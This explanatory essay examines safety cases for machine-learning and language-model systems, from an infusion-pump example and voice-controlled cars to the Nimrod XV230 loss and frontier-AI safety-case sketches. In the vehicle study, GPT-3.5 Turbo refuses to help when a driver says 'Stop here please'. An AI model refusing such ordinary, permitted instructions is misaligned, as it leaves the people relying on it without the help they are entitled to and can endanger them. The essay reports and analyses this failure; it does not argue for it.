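In GSN, engineers can mark an "assurance claim point" where a step needs an additional argument for why it should be trusted. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) applies this idea to context, evidence and reasoning. For a confidence threshold in the infusion system, the hospital would have to show that the calibration data are accurate, that they represent its wards, and that low confidence identifies dangerous errors.

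Festor and colleagues have already applied AMLAS to a problem close to the hospital's. They used it for the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of intravenous fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis. Paterson and colleagues report that the scope and safety requirements were a significant challenge, and that clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to define unsafe treatment together. AMLAS was designed mainly for conventional machine learning, such as image classifiers. Its stages 3 and 4 require evidence about data and training, much of which a hospital that rents a language model would lack.

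### Language models in vehicle control

*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from York and the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, examines what a safety argument for a language model in a car would look like. It tests Talk2Drive, an open-source system that turns a driver's speech into vehicle commands. Whisper transcribes the speech, and a language model then selects a command. The researchers spoke 30 commands to each of four models, ten each for motorway driving, intersections and parking.

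| Model | Average response time | Longest | Agreement with keyword rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 17 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 21 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 18 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | over 17.5 s | 105 s | 19 of 30 |

A car at 100 km/h travels about 86 metres during GPT-5.2's average response time, and almost 3 km during Gemini's longest. Feakins and colleagues conclude that models that reason before answering are unsuitable for this use. The times they measured are specific to these models and this set-up, and newer or smaller models may respond faster.

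The last column of the table does not measure correctness. The keyword rules responded to "Please speed up" by changing to the left lane, so a model that disagreed with them might have chosen better. Individual failures are more useful evidence. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo refused to help. In another case, Whisper returned no text for an instruction to slow down and move right, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to change to the left lane. A guard could reject an empty transcript or an invalid command, but engineers would still have to decide what the car should do next.

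Feakins and colleagues drew a GSN argument about delayed steering, with one branch for slow responses and another for value misalignment, where the system does not act as people intend. They marked three parts as incomplete:

- **Evaluation and fine-tuning:** The models made repeated errors when selecting commands, so a carmaker would have to train and test them further for the vehicle.
- **Safety monitor:** It was unclear how a monitor would work.
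- **Response time:** Most of the models were too slow for safe steering.

Thirty commands are too few to estimate how often such failures occur, and Feakins and colleagues do not try to. But a single refusal to stop is enough to defeat a claim that the system always stops when instructed.

### What standards and guidance ask for

Two ISO documents shaped the vehicle argument. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise from a system's limitations even when nothing has broken, and it requires acceptance criteria for each safety goal. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. Feakins and colleagues list five methods it suggests for value alignment: adversarial testing, an ethical framework, value specification, reward modelling and robustness testing. The list doesn't include a model's reported confidence, but it covers only alignment, so it doesn't show how the standard treats confidence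 scores used for other purposes.

A manufacturer of infusion pumps could include calibration results in the safety case that the FDA recommends, but would have to justify concluding from them that a setting is safe. The National Health Service in England has a supplement to AMLAS, *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, with further points for manufacturers of healthcare systems to consider.

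Aviation guidance is harder to apply to a language model. Bloomfield and Rushby report that DO-178C, the guidance for airliner software, sets 71 objectives for the most critical programs. One is that engineers can verify each low-level requirement, a detailed statement of what the code must do. A language model has no such requirements for its individual calculations, and a confidence score cannot replace them.

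The British nuclear regulator commissioned the safety consultancy Adelard to write *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026). The report recommends that engineers analyse the whole system, including its operators, before analysing the AI component. It says that assuring a model that keeps learning in use is infeasible in most cases, because engineers would have to show that every possible change is safe.

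None of the requirements described here lists a model's reported confidence as sufficient evidence that an output is correct, but none forbids manufacturers to submit it. How assessors would treat a well-calibrated score under each document remains an open question. A manufacturer that wants to use such a score should use it to support a narrow claim that a test can refute, such as that the system refers at least 90% of misread doses to a pharmacist.

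## When the safety case itself is plausible but wrong

An assessor reading a safety case is in much the same position as a nurse reading an infusion rate. An unsound safety case can have the same clear diagrams, long list of hazards and independent reviewer's signature that sound ones tend to have. The best-documented example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

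On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry, and the UK government published his report, *The Nimrod Review*, in October 2009.

The inquiry's summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct low in the fuselage. The danger came from design changes over about 20 years. The manufacturer fitted the original duct in about 1969, connected a further system to it in about 1979, and added permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

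New regulations in 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and a Ministry of Defence project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. They finished in 2005 and concluded that the aircraft was safe.

The list of hazards included the one that probably destroyed the aircraft, a fire from the duct (H73), but nobody assessed it properly. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was both. The project team later rated it "Tolerable", which Haddon-Cave says it plainly was not.

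Haddon-Cave gives several reasons why the reviewers accepted the case. At the handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that the work was complete and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. The project team had put a fairly junior person in charge and did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of them. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave adds that the sign-off took place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon", and that few people at the Nimrod's home base knew the safety case existed.

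A reviewer who hasn't read the reports is about as likely to approve an unsound case as a sound one, so QinetiQ's signature provided almost no evidence that the case was sound.

Many of those involved also assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. A long record of safe operation can be good evidence, but only for the same system in the same use. The refuelling equipment was newer than the aircraft, and the air force had been flying its ageing Nimrods much harder since the late 1990s. There had also been warnings, including fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s and a ruptured duct on another Nimrod in November 2004.

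### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the problem lies in the method as well as in how people carry it out. In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson writes that "there is always a way to argue that something is safe", whether or not it is. People trying to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and interpret ambiguous evidence as support, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. Leveson concludes that regulators should not certify a system based on an argument for its safety.

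Leveson's alternative is to search for ways the system could cause harm. She reports that when a team with no stake in the outcome did this for a new American missile defence system, they found so many ways to launch a missile by accident that deployment and testing stopped for six months. In many of these scenarios every component worked as intended, so testing the components separately would not have revealed them. This is her account of her own method, but it shows the kind of hazard that could be missing from an argument for safety.

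Leveson also says that the Nimrod inquiry placed the main responsibility for the accident on the use of safety cases. That goes further than Haddon-Cave did. The inquiry blamed design flaws, organisational failures and the poor quality of the Nimrod safety case, which it called the best opportunity to find the design flaws. Haddon-Cave agrees that military safety cases tended to be "self-fulfilling prophesies", but still calls the method invaluable. The inquiry recommended keeping it under the name "Risk Cases", to remind engineers that their task is to manage risk rather than assume safety.

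### Deliberate challenge

Supporters of safety cases reply that engineers can build the search for problems into the method. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) proposes that each time engineers add a level to the argument, they look for defeaters, which Hawkins calls "challenges", and deal with them before continuing. The worked example is an insulin pump whose hazard list at first contains low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection.

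| Challenge | Response |
|---|---|
| The design document may not match the pump as built | Argue from how engineers wrote and reviewed the document |
| A user may modify the pump | Cite tests showing that users cannot |
| People may not use the pump as the guide describes | Train them, and audit how they use it |
| The list may leave out a hazard | Argue from how engineers made the list, and collect reports from users |
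| Earlier pumps caused allergic reactions | Add the hazard to the list and a new claim to the argument |

The allergic reactions are the most persuasive part of the example, because an engineer found them in the record of earlier pumps and could not have found them by rereading the argument. The response to a possibly incomplete list is weaker. It depends partly on a clear process and qualified staff, and Haddon-Cave criticised audits of military safety cases for examining the process instead of the substance. Reports from users are better evidence, but they arrive only after patients have been exposed to the hazard. The example also illustrates the method but does not test whether engineers who follow it find more flaws.

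More challenges might not have been enough for the Nimrod, because H73 was already on the list but had not been resolved. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) ask developers to record each defeater and how they resolved it, which helps reviewers. A rule against signing a case with open defeaters would have stopped the Nimrod's case at the handover if the reviewers had looked at the list. It would not have prevented the project team from closing H73 with a wrong rating.

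Hawkins's method also includes an independent review. Peter Wilkinson, who helped to develop the British offshore safety-case regime, regards independent review as the main protection against confirmation bias. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, his reply to Leveson's *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), argues that this is why the British and Australian offshore regimes emphasise rigorous challenge by a well-qualified regulator, and that Leveson neglects the regulator's role.

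In *The Next Accident Awaits*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Leveson (2014) answers that review cannot help if engineers lack methods to determine whether a system has met its safety goals. Without such methods, reviewers also have to judge by impression, and Leveson's concern about confirmation bias applies to them too. This objection is serious for language models, because nobody can yet inspect one and establish how often it will fail. It is weaker for the hospital's formula check, which a reviewer can test directly.

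Another member of the list, Peter Ladkin, thought that "confirmation bias" was the wrong diagnosis. Leveson (2014), in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, quotes his message and disputes its definition of the term. Ladkin describes a reader who faces hundreds of pages, doesn't understand half of the mathematics, and accepts the conclusion because honest people put a lot of work into the case. This is closer to trusting an answer because it is fluent than to confirmation bias. Biased writers need somebody to argue against them, whereas overwhelmed readers need a shorter case that they can follow. The Nimrod's safety case probably needed both remedies. Diagrams don't necessarily make a long case easier to judge. Haddon-Cave saw some that were several yards long and warns of "a false comfort in complexity".

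The hospital could ask a pharmacist who had no part in the project to write a countercase, an argument that the infusion system will exceed its target. The pharmacist would look for evidence such as weights in pounds or hurried confirmations at night. This should reduce the bias, though it may not remove it. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias.

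### Evidence that safety cases improve safety

Both sides of this debate agree that there is little good evidence about whether safety cases work. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases*, describe the evidence as poor, although they work at the University of York, where much of the method originated. The main earlier review relied on published literature and on interviews in which practitioners assessed their own work. Habli and colleagues consider reports of large projects that used safety cases successfully to be little more than detailed anecdotes.

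Wilkinson quotes the most relevant study, which the consultancy Vectra prepared in 2003. It found good support for the view that the British regulations improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never thought about their operations in such a structured way before writing the safety case. Views were mixed on whether safety culture improved, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. These findings are about intermediate steps rather than accidents.

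It is hard to tell from accident figures whether safety cases work, because disasters are rare. Suppose an industry has one every ten years on average, and safety cases halve the rate. Over 20 years, the expected number falls from two to one. But if disasters occur independently, there would still be two or more in about 26% of such periods at the lower rate, and at most one in about 41% at the higher rate. Other changes, such as new technology or stricter inspections, would make the comparison harder. In the 2011 paper, Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had experienced much higher accident rates. Wilkinson objects that she gave no source and that published North Sea data do not support the claim.

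Habli and colleagues point out that weak evidence of a benefit is not evidence that there is none, and that the evidence for most other safety activities is also weak. They think researchers should compare safety cases with alternatives, such as detailed rules for a particular industry, instead of asking whether safety cases work, because a safety case takes money and attention that engineers could spend on something else. They also want studies of how safety cases have their effects. For example, having to write the argument themselves may help engineers understand a system better.

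### Safety cases written by language models

If safety cases work mainly in that way, a hospital that asked a language model to write one could lose most of the benefit even if every statement in it were true. The document would also read well whether or not its argument was sound.

Two NASA researchers looked for evidence on how well models do this work. Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, found 14 works on the subject. Seven proposed that models write all or part of an argument, six that they suggest defeaters, and four that they translate parts of an argument into formal logic, with some works proposing more than one use. Only eight described a study of how well the idea worked. The studies used three kinds of test:

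- **Knowledge checks** ask the model about safety-case notation, for example how many kinds of element a diagram can contain.
- **Replication checks** compare the model's output with an argument or a list of defeaters that people have already written.
- **Comparative studies** use a similar comparison to find out which model or prompt does best.

A knowledge check is weak evidence that a model can write a good argument, because the answers are in manuals that anyone can find online. A model, like a person, could know every symbol in the notation and still write a bad argument.

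Replication checks seem more relevant. In one, researchers asked a model for defeaters to 58 propositions in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. Human assessors rated each match as complete, partial or absent, and the researchers reported complete matches for more than half of the defeaters. Graydon and Lehman give several reasons why this does not show that a model can judge a real safety case. The published examples are older than the models, so the models may have learned them in training. The examples are also small, academic ones that leave out much of what real safety assurance requires.

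Even a perfect match would show only that the model had produced the same argument as the people. If their list omitted an important defeater, a model that also omitted it would still get full marks, and finding it would not raise a model's score. A model that exactly reproduced the Nimrod safety case would have rated the duct as "Tolerable". To test whether a model's arguments are sound, researchers would need cases with known flaws, preferably flaws that experts had missed at first.

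Graydon and Lehman also give an example of a fluent mistake. A Google search for safety cases for "PES", which presumably meant programmable electronic systems, returned an AI-written summary about personal protective equipment. The summary correctly explained claims, evidence and arguments, but then recommended masks and gloves. Anyone who knew the abbreviation would notice this mistake, but an equally large one about an unfamiliar subsystem could be much harder to notice.

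They concluded in May 2025 that the studies had not shown that any proposed use works. Models have improved a great deal since then. A better model may well write better arguments, but it will also score better on a replication check for reasons unrelated to soundness, so engineers still need a different kind of test.

### Language models as reviewers

Automating review is attractive because safety cases can be very long. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar et al., 2025) mentions one for an air traffic control system that exceeds 500 pages and refers to almost 400 other documents. Human reviewers faced with so much material may check the presentation and neglect the argument.

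Yu and colleagues turned established review criteria into formal rules, used the rules to write prompts, and had four models review safety cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. DeepSeek-R1 did best and GPT-4.1 second best, ahead of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models found and described some real problems, but they also invented others, and some of their comments were too general to help a developer. Yu and colleagues conclude that people still have to refine the reviews.

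The reviews were scored for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, but a review can have all three and still miss the flaw that matters. The hospital would need to know how often the model misses serious flaws, as it would for a nurse or any other guard. To measure this, it could plant serious flaws in copies of its safety case, such as a test that contains no children's orders, and count how many the model finds.

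The best argument for using models here is that they can suggest doubts for a person to check. Suppose a model lists 40 possible defeaters for the hospital's argument, and 39 are irrelevant. An engineer who takes ten minutes to dismiss each of those will spend six and a half hours, but checking the remaining one, that some weights are in pounds, may prevent an overdose. A false suggestion wastes time, whereas a false statement in a model-written argument could become part of the case for starting the pump. The engineer also doesn't have to trust the model, because they can check the patient records for mixed units.

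This reasoning applies only to doubts the model raises. If it raises none, the hospital has learned much less. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the case contains a serious flaw, and the model finds 60% of such flaws and never reports one in a sound case. If its review finds nothing, the chance of a serious flaw is still about 15%. If the same model wrote the argument, the chance could be higher, because a model may overlook its own mistakes.

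Graydon and Lehman also object that supervising a model is a different task from thinking through a system's hazards, and that nobody knows how well people supervise models. Engineers under pressure might check the model's list of problems and stop looking for others themselves. They could reduce this risk by writing their own list first, but the model would then save little time. Graydon and Lehman also suggest comparing the models with cheaper aids, such as a checklist of common defeaters. A useful experiment would give the same flawed safety case to engineers with a model, engineers with a checklist and engineers with neither, and count the flaws each group finds.

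### Safety-case sketches for frontier AI

Since 2024, researchers have published outlines, or "sketches", of safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Most are arguments that a model will not cause a catastrophe, for example by helping somebody carry out a cyberattack. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) examine these sketches from the viewpoint of safety engineering. They credit the sketches with rigorous methods for evaluating models, but think the arguments differ too much from established practice.

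One of their criticisms is that a published sketch leaves out the argument between its evidence and its claim. The sketch includes the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, and places evidence directly beneath it. If that evidence is that the model failed a set of hacking tasks, someone still has to explain why the tasks resemble real attacks, why the testers would have brought out the model's full abilities, and why attackers could not do better with other tools. Each explanation can have defeaters, and reviewers have nowhere to record them in a diagram that goes straight from the test to the claim. The claim of "no risk" is also stronger than any finite set of tests could support.

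Another criticism, from Feakins and colleagues, is that many sketches consider only the finished model. They say such a case treats the model as safe because its developer tested it and found no problem. They contrast this with aircraft, which are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, not simply because test flights did not crash. A case for a frontier model should therefore include evidence from its development, such as how the developer chose the training data and what it did when it found a hazard. They warn that a case without this history could become "paper safety", a document that approves a decision already made.

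The demand for an explicit argument is well founded, and adding one to the sketches would not require changing their tests. The demand for evidence from development is harder to meet. An aircraft engineer can often explain how a design decision prevents a particular failure. Removing dangerous material from a model's training data gives no such assurance, so the developer still relies heavily on testing the finished model. Some of the sketches also acknowledge this gap. Feakins and colleagues note that one foundational paper deliberately covers only deployment decisions and says that developers could adapt its framework to training decisions.

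Feakins and colleagues argue that frontier developers who justify safety cases by their record in other industries should also adopt those industries' methods. But Habli, who contributed to that paper, had described this record in an earlier one as poorly supported by evidence. Frontier developers have good reason to borrow the search for hazards and the explicit argument, because these make mistakes easier to find, but they can't yet cite evidence that a safety case built this way would prevent a catastrophe.
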